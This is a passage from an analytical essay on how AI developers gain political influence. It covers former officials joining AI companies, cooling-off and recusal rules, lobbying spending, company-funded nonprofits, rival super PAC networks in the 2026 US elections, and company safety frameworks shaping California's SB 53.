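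The SEC study compares lawyers' average results, so it could miss the kind of favour in the example above. It also does not cover cases the SEC never brought, rule-making, or the agency's leaders. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, told *The New York Times* that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that any single study could track every effect. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the research on departing SEC staff and called it inconclusive.

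Both results can be true. An examiner knows which firm filed each application, so she can easily be lenient toward one that might later hire her. An SEC lawyer builds her reputation in public, where any firm that might hire her can see it.

### What lobbyists sell

Former officials may be worth hiring for their expertise or their contacts. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by examining lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist kept their knowledge of law and procedure but lost a contact. The lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average, immediately and permanently, and it fell further if the senator had been more senior.

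The drop in lobbyists' revenue also appeared in a small group of unexpected Senate departures, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). This matters because a scandal or lost majority that leads a senator to leave might also hurt the lobbyist. In an earlier column, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at $177,000 a year.

Three-quarters of the revenue remained, so contacts can't explain all of it. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found evidence that both contacts and expertise matter. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists with ties to that politician followed, even though the committee dealt with different subjects. A tax expert has little reason to start lobbying on defence, but someone who sells access does. The paper also found a group of experts whom politicians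 of both parties listened to. Connections earned a more consistent premium than expertise did.

### Moves in AI up to late 2026

Developers have hired people who held very different kinds of public office, after very different intervals.

| Public role | Company | Date of move | Time since leaving the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of the US National Security Agency | OpenAI (board) | June 2024 | About four months |
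| UK prime minister | Microsoft and Anthropic (adviser) | October 2025 | 15 months |
| US deputy national security adviser | Meta | January 2026 | Eight years |
| White House adviser who drafted the AI Action Plan | OpenAI | June 2026 | About ten months |
| Chair of a UK research agency | Anthropic | September 2026 | None |
| US Army secretary | OpenAI | November 2026 | Two months |

The interval between leaving office and joining a developer matters because someone who left eight years ago can hardly have been seeking a job at an AI company that was not yet building frontier models. But contacts can last for years after someone leaves office. Fortune (2026) described Dina Powell McCormick, who joined Meta, as having deep ties to the Trump family.

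Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, will advise OpenAI's public and private partners on using AI for national security. In office he had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, according to *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). That policy could help OpenAI, which sells commercial software, but it could also help hundreds of other suppliers and save the Army money. None of this shows that he favoured OpenAI, but the gap of only two months between his resignation and his hiring leaves people wondering whether he did.

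Under Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, the US AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). Kelly left the institute in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, 2026). He had worked in the Obama White House and helped advance SB 53, the California transparency law, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic任命前白宫官员应对特朗普AI监管挑战* (2026).

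Officials from both American parties have made such moves. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes these moves, profiles Ball in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Its researcher Beaty covers Biden officials in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). Congressional aides also make such moves. In October 2024, OpenAI hired a lobbyist who had worked for Senator Lindsey Graham for five years.

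People also move from industry into government. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both technology investors, became architects of the Trump administration's AI policy. By June 2026 Sacks had stepped back from daily involvement and Krishnan was about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior staff from developers. Jade Leung, whom the Cabinet Office announced as the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, had worked at OpenAI.

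In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the renamed American institute, then replaced Burns within days. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). According to MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* attributed the replacement to the White House realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

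If the *Post* is right, the government lost a frontier researcher because of the researcher's former employer. The replacement, Chris Fall, came from a research nonprofit and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned after three months, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to an official, the appointment was always temporary. In November the institute still had no permanent director, and its $10 million budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

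### From patents and finance to AI

No one has yet done a study like these on AI officials, and there may never be enough officials for one. A patent examiner decides hundreds of cases alone, while only a handful of people test frontier models, usually in teams. Whether they were too lenient is also much harder to judge afterwards. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) reviews research on several agencies and notes that the revolving door looks harmful at some but not others.

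In some ways the temptation should be greater in AI. Examiners didn't know which of many law firms would have a job for them, so they had to favour firms across a whole neighbourhood. Someone who tests frontier models knows that only a few companies build them. Examiners were most lenient when firms were hiring, and AI developers have been hiring for years. The pay gap is also wider. An examiner earning between $75,000 and $104,000 could start at up to $160,000 in a law firm, whereas an AI developer may offer a good engineer several times a government salary.

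On the other hand, a tester who finds a dangerous flaw that the company missed has given every developer a reason to hire her. This makes the human capital hypothesis more plausible for technical staff than for political appointees, whom companies are more likely to hire for their contacts. The job a developer offers partly shows its reasons for hiring. A developer that hires a former tester to find flaws in its own models probably wants her skill, but the studies of lobbyists are a better guide if her job is to call her old office.

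A test can also be repeated to check its result, unlike a White House meeting. If two testers examine each model and one of them has no plans to leave for a developer, an overly lenient result from the other will stand out.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off rule restricts what former officials may do for a time after leaving government. US law permanently bars a former federal official from representing anyone else to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or a lawsuit, in which the official was personally and substantially involved. For a year after leaving, senior officials also may not contact their old department on someone else's behalf.

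These rules leave large gaps. A general regulation or a bill usually isn't a "specific matter", so an official could write a rule on frontier models, join a developer and later lobby on it. The one-year rule covers contact but doesn't cover advice. After a head of SEC enforcement joined a law firm, the Project on Government Oversight pointed out that he could still help clients behind the scenes. Rules that apply only to registered lobbyists are even weaker, because some people who influence policy never register. Draca, one of the economists who studied lobbyists' revenue, has since tried to estimate how many may be evading the reporting rules.

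A ban on working for developers at all would close the gaps, but it would also keep many engineers from taking government jobs. Suppose an engineer earns $180,000 in government and could earn $600,000 at a developer. If she has to spend a year elsewhere at her government salary, the ban costs her $420,000, more than two years of her government pay. Paying her $600,000 instead would remove the problem, but sixteen engineers at that salary would use up almost all of the American institute's $10 million.

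Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against treating their results as a case for a ban, although those results look like the best evidence for one. A ban could keep talented people out of the patent office, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. None of the four main studies compared officials who faced a cooling-off rule with officials who didn't, so they don't show how well such rules work.

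I'd be wrong to treat all officials alike, though.

A year without government contact matters to a company that hired a political appointee for access, but makes almost no difference when the hire is a tester valued for her technical skill. The sensible rule is therefore to strictly ban lobbying, including behind-the-scenes advice and work on general rules, but allow technical jobs. Britain's appointments watchdog took a similar approach when Rishi Sunak, who founded the country's AI institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. It let him take the jobs but told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office.

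### Recusal and shares

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic tested the limits of recusal, the practice of staying out of decisions in which one has a conflict of interest. Clifford had written the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. He planned to remain ARIA's chair while running Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America.

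Officials learned of the plan on 31 July 2026 and agreed safeguards in August, according to the science minister's letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and not use ARIA's information to help the company. The public heard about the job on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to manage (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

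Clifford decided on 6 September to resign, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. *The Guardian* reported that pressure from MPs had forced him out, as Stan noted in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026). He was to remain as chair until 6 November under tighter terms. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. Onwurah said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

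The tighter terms also kept Clifford out of decisions about the wider AI sector that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic. This was a sensible addition, because a decision about OpenAI can help Anthropic as much as a decision about Anthropic itself. But recusal this broad is practical only in some roles. ARIA funds work in many fields, so its chair could step aside on AI and still have plenty to do, while the director of an AI testing institute would have little left to work on.

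Shares create a similar problem for people who join government from a developer. If an official holds $5 million of a company's shares and a decision raises their value by 2%, she gains $100,000. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in specific matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. Officials who sell shares to comply can often postpone the tax on their gains. For an official who works mainly on AI, selling is better than recusal because it removes the financial incentive and lets her keep doing her job, though she may still have friends at the company or hope to be hired there again.

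### What the hiring company owes

Most of these rules bind the official, but the company knows about a job offer before anyone in government does. It should not discuss jobs with an official who is deciding something that affects it. If the official raises the subject, the company should ask her to tell her ethics office and step aside from the decision before they discuss it further. Rules on job offers should apply from the first conversation rather than from the signing of a contract, because the conflict of interest begins when the two sides start talking.

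A developer that hires a former official should keep her off the matters she handled in government, and she should not advise its lobbyists on them either. It should publish her former role, her start date and the subjects she may not work on, so that officials who get a call from her colleagues can tell whether she is behind it. Government AI testers who move to a developer need a further safeguard, because someone who has tested unreleased models from several developers knows secrets about her new employer's rivals. Those rivals will share less with the government's testing institute if they expect its staff to take such secrets with them.

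A developer also has duties to staff who leave for government. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell without its consent, so the developer should let departing staff sell theirs at a fair price. It should not promise to rehire them or pay them a bonus for entering government. If it lets them keep shares they would normally forfeit by leaving, it should offer the same terms to anyone who goes into public service, whichever agency they join and whatever they think of the company's policies.

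## Paying for influence: lobbyists, allied groups and elections

Hiring a former official is one of the cheaper ways to gain influence. Developers and the people who run or finance them spend far more on lobbyists, allied organisations and elections. US law makes some of this money easy to trace and lets donors hide the rest.

### Lobbying budgets

From July to September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

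The quarter before allows a comparison of all six companies.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Nvidia | about $3.0 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | about $1.9 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

The figures for Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic's figure is its total for the first half of the year ($3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*) minus its first-quarter total ($1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)). Nvidia's figure is an estimate from POGO's combined totals.

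The newer companies account for most of the growth. Anthropic spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, while Google and Microsoft spend about what they did in earlier years. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Issue One, a political reform group, counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress.

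These totals cover everything a company lobbies about. OpenAI's filing for the second quarter listed copyright and cloud computing, and Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety and energy as well as AI transparency. Counts of AI lobbyists include people who hardly work on AI. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, reported working on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, but a hospital lobbyist who raised the subject once counts as much as someone who works for OpenAI full time.

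In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, added up the digital industry's entries in the EU's lobbying register. They found that the industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, about a third more than in 2023. Meta spent about €10 million of this, Microsoft €7 million and Google €4.5 million.

### What the filings leave out

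US federal lobbying reports leave out what the lobbyist asked for, so a company that wanted to strengthen the FRONTIER Act and one that wanted to defeat it could file identical entries. Anthropic's draft bill would not have appeared in its reports either. Colorado requires lobbyists to say whether they support, oppose, want to amend or are only monitoring each bill, which suggests that requiring them to disclose their positions is practical.

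Federal law also leaves out many of the people who persuade officials. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of her working time over three months on lobbying, including preparation. An engineer who spends two full weeks of a quarter briefing Senate offices has used about 15% of her time, so the company doesn't have to name her, even if the senators found her more convincing than anyone else.

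The totals are not strictly comparable because companies may choose between two legal definitions of lobbying, one of which includes work in the states and appeals to the public. Companies that use the narrower definition leave out their campaigns over the California, New York and Illinois laws, and anyone who wants those figures has to look for them state by state.

Trade associations file lobbying disclosures under their own names, so a company can praise a safety bill in public while its membership fees help pay for the campaign against it. This would violate the principle of corporate political responsibility, which is that companies should keep their political activity consistent with their stated values, but the company has broken no disclosure rule.

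In the EU's register, organisations estimate their yearly lobbying costs in broad bands and list the legislation they track and the associations they belong to. Commissioners and senior officials may meet lobbyists only if they are registered, and must publish the date and subject of each meeting. Outsiders can therefore see who met whom, which American filings don't show. But the register doesn't include the papers that lobbyists hand over. OpenAI's 2022 paper on the AI Act became public only because a journalist requested it under freedom of information rules. The register also reveals little about lobbying of national governments, which have to approve EU laws too.

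### Charities that echo their donors

When officials doubt a company's advice, they may consult a nonprofit that is less independent of the company than it looks. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies to comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. They found that shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments too.

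This doesn't prove that the grants changed anyone's opinion. A company may choose groups that already agree with it, and the money may only let them afford to comment. The official can be misled either way. Suppose she starts at even odds that a rule is too strict, and doubles those odds each time an independent source says it is. After a company and a charity both object that the rule is too strict, she is at 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. But if the charity commented only because the company paid for its work, she has learned little from its comment, and her odds should be closer to 2 to 1, or 67%.

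The finding also complicates Tran and colleagues' evidence that civil society groups cited more sources than businesses did in their comments on AI. They classified commenters by type of organisation, so a group that a developer funds would still count as civil society.

Some corporate giving also follows political power. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi found that company foundations gave more to charities in a representative's district after the representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. When a representative left Congress, donations to the district fell for a time. They estimated that about 6% of corporate charitable giving was politically motivated, an amount more than twice what corporate political action committees gave to candidates. Social responsibility programmes can accompany lobbying and sometimes serve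 the same purpose, although Favotto and Kollman found that companies' reports on these programmes rarely name the policies the companies lobby for.

The researchers could trace these grants because US foundations have to publish them. A company that gives directly generally doesn't have to disclose its donations to the public. Officials who receive comments on an AI rule would therefore need to ask each nonprofit whether a developer funds it.

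### What the money buys

Researchers who look for the effects of political money in different places have reached results that seem to conflict.

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington between 1999 and 2002 for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They found little relationship between how much money a side had and whether it won. Policy did not change on most of the issues. Rich and poor groups were often on the same side, so the opposing sides were closer in wealth than the individual groups were. Existing policy also tended to reflect the advantages powerful groups had in earlier fights, so a rich group could benefit from it without winning anything new.

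Money seems to matter more for getting a meeting. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran an experiment with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told randomly chosen offices that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

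Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) examines energy legislation in the 2007–08 Congress. She estimated that lobbying had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law, yet earned companies an average return of more than 130%. The estimate depends on her model of how companies decide how much to spend on lobbying.

In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies that had donated to candidates who narrowly won with companies that had donated to candidates who narrowly lost. If donations bought valuable favours, the winners' donors should have gained stock market value, but the researchers found no sign that they did.

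A calculation with invented figures shows how all four results could be true. Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying for a law that would be worth $1 billion to it, and raises the law's chance of passing from 10% to 10.24%. Its expected gain is

0.0024 × $1 billion = $2.4 million,

a return of 140%. Nobody could detect this effect in a sample of 98 issues, where chance alone would typically move the share of successes by about three percentage points. The stock market wouldn't register it either, since $2.4 million is 0.0024% of the value of a $100 billion company. The lobbying would still have been a good investment, and a meeting that the company could not otherwise have got might be how it worked.

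The stock market result also covers only small gifts. A corporate political action committee may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, so the lack of a visible return on such gifts is weak evidence about a group that can spend $8 million against one candidate.

The stakes for frontier developers are larger than in most of this research. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). If a federal law would change one company's value by 1%, or $10 billion, shifting the law's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10 million to that company. Neither company spent that much on federal lobbying in any of the first three quarters of 2026. Both will very likely spend more, even if their lobbyists lose most of the time.

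A developer's chief executive hardly needs to donate to get a meeting, because senators already want to know what the next model can do. Money is more useful for reaching lawmakers who would rather not listen, and for making them worry about the consequences of refusing.

### Two election networks and their donors

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may also spend on elections as long as this isn't its main activity, and it usually doesn't have to disclose its donors. Critics call such spending "dark money".

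Two networks formed to influence AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. The larger, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million and wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A few months later, two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one super PAC for Republicans and another for Democrats. Public First also has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Public First Action, which had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

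People often speak of "OpenAI's super PAC" and "Anthropic's super PAC", but the money comes from different kinds of donor.

| Donor | Kind of money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Investors | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | Executive | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million |
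| Dario Amodei and five Anthropic employees | Executive and staff | Public First's super PAC | over $2.2 million |

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites federal filings for the Leading the Future figures. *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (InternetUA, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the total for Amodei and his colleagues. The Brockmans' gift is more than OpenAI would spend on federal lobbying in five years at its second-quarter 2026 rate.

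Some political money from people in AI has no clear connection to AI policy. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a frontier developer, gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and October 2026, according to Shultz's *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (2026). That is far more than both AI networks spent, but Musk also makes cars and rockets and owns a social network, so it is unclear how much of the money was about AI. Meta set up its own super PAC with company money in 2025 to support candidates in state elections.

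Who has to answer for a donation depends on whose money it was. Anthropic's directors approved spending the company's money, so they owe the public an explanation of what they wanted in return. Brockman has the same right as any citizen to spend his own money on politics. But he became rich through OpenAI, helps to run it, and gave to a group whose aims match much of what the company has asked for, so lawmakers will take his gift as a sign of what OpenAI wants. The company can at least tell them whether they are right. The same applies to Amodei's personal gift of $1 million, which the super PAC could use to support or oppose candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

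Anthropic's own donations came with a restriction on election spending. When the company announced its first $20 million in February, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the money would go to back candidates. In its announcement, the company had mentioned public education and promoting safeguards but no limit on election spending. In July, when it gave another $20 million, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

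A restriction like this may change little, because money for one purpose frees up money for another. Suppose Public First Action raises $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $30 million of it on public education, leaving $30 million for elections. If Anthropic then gives $20 million for education only, the group can move $20 million of its other money from education to elections, where it would then have $50 million to spend. The restriction affects the group's spending only if Anthropic gives more than the group would have spent on education anyway. If Anthropic gave $40 million, the group would have to spend an extra $10 million on education. Whether the actual restriction has any effect depends on the group's budget, which it doesn't have to publish.

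The super PAC Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Intercept*. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to *The Intercept*'s request for comment. If a super PAC pays a company that exists only to pass the money on, the super PAC's filings may not show who finally received it.

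### The Bores primary

Most of the two networks' money went into primaries. The largest fight was over the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, as a state assemblyman.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by February 2026, opponents of AI regulation had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000. Sataua reported that by the June vote, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to calculate a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. The race drew more than $40 million from outside groups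 of all kinds, making it the most expensive House primary of the year.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had spent $8.1 million opposing Bores, but the winner supported AI regulation too. Public First had spent nearly twice as much backing Bores. Neither group could claim that its money had bought the policy it wanted from that seat.

What happened to Bores could still have served as a warning to other lawmakers. A network with $30 million can spend $5 million in only six races, but every member of the House can imagine being a target. The crypto industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, had shown how this works when it spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and took credit for his loss. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came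 from lawmakers' fear of it. Election filings would not show that a lawmaker had dropped an AI bill because of what happened to Bores.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats across the 2026 elections. They became cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank on 26 October, and most of what it spent on the general election went to safe seats.

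The table lists some of the closest races in which either network spent money, using figures from Sataua and White.

| Race | Money from the AI networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres | Lost |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), from Leading the Future | Lost |
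| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican), from Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Lost |
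| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), from Public First | Won |

The results don't show that AI money is useless, because Democrats won six of these seven races in a year when they took control of Congress, and a candidate's party predicts the result much better than the source of the AI money does. Measuring the money's effect would require knowing how Graham would have done without it. It may have hurt her, since her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" over the donations. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day, according to Stan.

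Success rates are no better as evidence. After the election, Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. A group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

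Supporting safe candidates can still make sense, because they will be in Congress the next year and a donor may hope they will remember who helped, even though they didn't need the money to win. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that some of them will, at least when scheduling meetings. If that was the plan, whom these members meet in 2027 and how they vote on preemption would be better evidence of whether it worked than the vote totals.

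Some donors had lost enthusiasm before election day. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". Employees had pressed him to stop, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

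### Is it right to fund a counterweight?

Anthropic has defended its donations as a response to the money given to opposing groups. In February, Anthropic (2026) said there were few organised efforts to support politicians who understood the risks of AI, while "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts". Carson, of Public First, promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

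The argument for a second fund is that a lawmaker who expects $8 million in attack advertisements for supporting a safety bill, and no help in answering them, has a reason to drop the bill whatever its merits. The fund would remove that reason, so the lawmaker could decide on the evidence, or at least without fearing only one side. If that is right, a developer that wants regulation but stays out of elections leaves its allies without help when they are attacked for agreeing with it.

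Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October 2026 that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That was roughly true when Leading the Future launched, but it was no longer true when he said it. Public First had spent more than Leading the Future on Bores, and its nonprofit had raised $80 million before Anthropic's second gift.

The main objection is that each side's spending gives the other a reason to spend more. A simple contest shows why. Suppose two camps spend a and b on getting their preferred law, which is worth $100 million to each, and that a camp's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The camp that spends a can expect to gain

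$100 million × a/(a + b) − a.

A camp that spends a against a rival's b does best when an extra dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected gain, which happens when $100 million × b/(a + b)² = 1. The camps are in the same position, so a = b and each spends $25 million. Each then has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if both had spent $1 million. The additional $48 million they spend between them pays for advertising but doesn't change the odds.

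The contest supports both sides of the dispute. If one camp stayed out, the other would win with a token sum, so a camp that believes in its cause has good reason to take part. But both would be better off if they could agree to stop at $1 million. Spending in 2026 looks something like this. Public First formed to counter Leading the Future, and spending on Bores grew from under $2 million in February to over $20 million by June. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days at the end of that month, which its organisers attributed to anger at the other side's attacks.

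A counterweight can also leave lawmakers dependent on a different donor. A representative who believes that Public First's money saved her seat will probably want to keep its support, and she knows which developer gave its nonprofit $40 million. She may find it harder to vote against something Anthropic wants, such as a clause the company drafted for a bill. Anthropic says that the policies it supports through Public First Action are not for its own benefit, because they mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Many of them do, but they also include stricter export controls on chips, which would serve national security and also hold back the Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic.

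Having two rich networks doesn't give everyone else a fair hearing. The networks disagree about preemption and mandatory safeguards, which matter a great deal to frontier developers, but many voters in 2026 were more concerned about data centres, electricity bills and jobs. The Campaign Legal Center treats both networks as one industry's attempt to gain influence, and says AI developers, executives and investors have given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. It wants to undo the legal framework that allows unlimited spending on elections, which would take either a constitutional amendment or a change in how the Supreme Court interprets the First Amendment.

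Until then, the counterweight argument can justify some spending, but only while there is opposing spending to balance. It is a much stronger reason to defend a lawmaker whom the other side has attacked than to choose a challenger and pay for the campaign. It also gives a donor a reason to spend less when its opponents do. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, a fifth of what it started with, and one of its largest donors had declined to give again. If it stays that size, Anthropic will need a different argument to justify spending another $20 million.

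## When company practice becomes the legal standard

A developer can influence the law without contacting a legislator. Lawmakers who want to regulate something new often start from what companies already do, because those practices are written down and have proved feasible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicted in 2025 that the leading firms' practices would become a benchmark for the rest of the industry, and some of those practices are now law.

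### From a company policy to SB 53

The rule on risk thresholds in SB 53, California's transparency law, began as a company policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into "AI Safety Levels". The company promised to strengthen its safeguards before going further if tests showed a model had a dangerous ability, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, with a risk scale from low to critical. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies and state the threshold at which a risk would become intolerable.

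In September 2025, SB 53 made the promise a legal duty. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". That wording closely fits Anthropic's levels, and Anthropic wrote an early draft that became one of the bill's sources. But several companies used tiers by then, so the wording alone doesn't prove who supplied it.

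The legislature adopted the form of the companies' policies but let the companies decide the content. SB 53 doesn't limit how high a threshold may be or specify which safeguards must follow when a model reaches it. A developer has to obey its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten theirs and explained the changes publicly, which is all that SB 53 would require. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready in advance.

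OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would extend the template to federal law. Under what the company calls "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override the states. Khan considers the transparency duties the easiest part of the blueprint to enact, because Congress could copy them from existing company frameworks and reports. But each developer would write its own framework, report on itself and decide what to withhold, and the yearly audit would check only whether the developer had followed its framework. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions.

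### Can safety work be a way to avoid regulation?

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use protective technologies to escape oversight. One of the two ways they describe is to use a technique that places a company's conduct outside an existing law. In federated learning, for example, a model trains on data that stays on people's phones, and the company collects only the resulting updates. The company may then say that it never collected the personal data that privacy law protects, although it still learned from that data.

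A company can also use its safety practices to shape future law. If developers design the evaluations, publish the results and define what counts as a safe model, officials may come to see regulation as checking those evaluations. The companies then control the standard even after it becomes compulsory. Yew and Judge's argument doesn't depend on the techniques being useless, because a test can find real dangers and still draw attention away from harms it doesn't measure.

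OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom fits this description fairly well. OpenAI asked California to count signing the EU's code of practice as compliance, which would have let a voluntary commitment in Europe replace a legal duty in California. The request also had an innocent explanation, since duplicate paperwork about a risk can waste time that engineers could spend reducing it.

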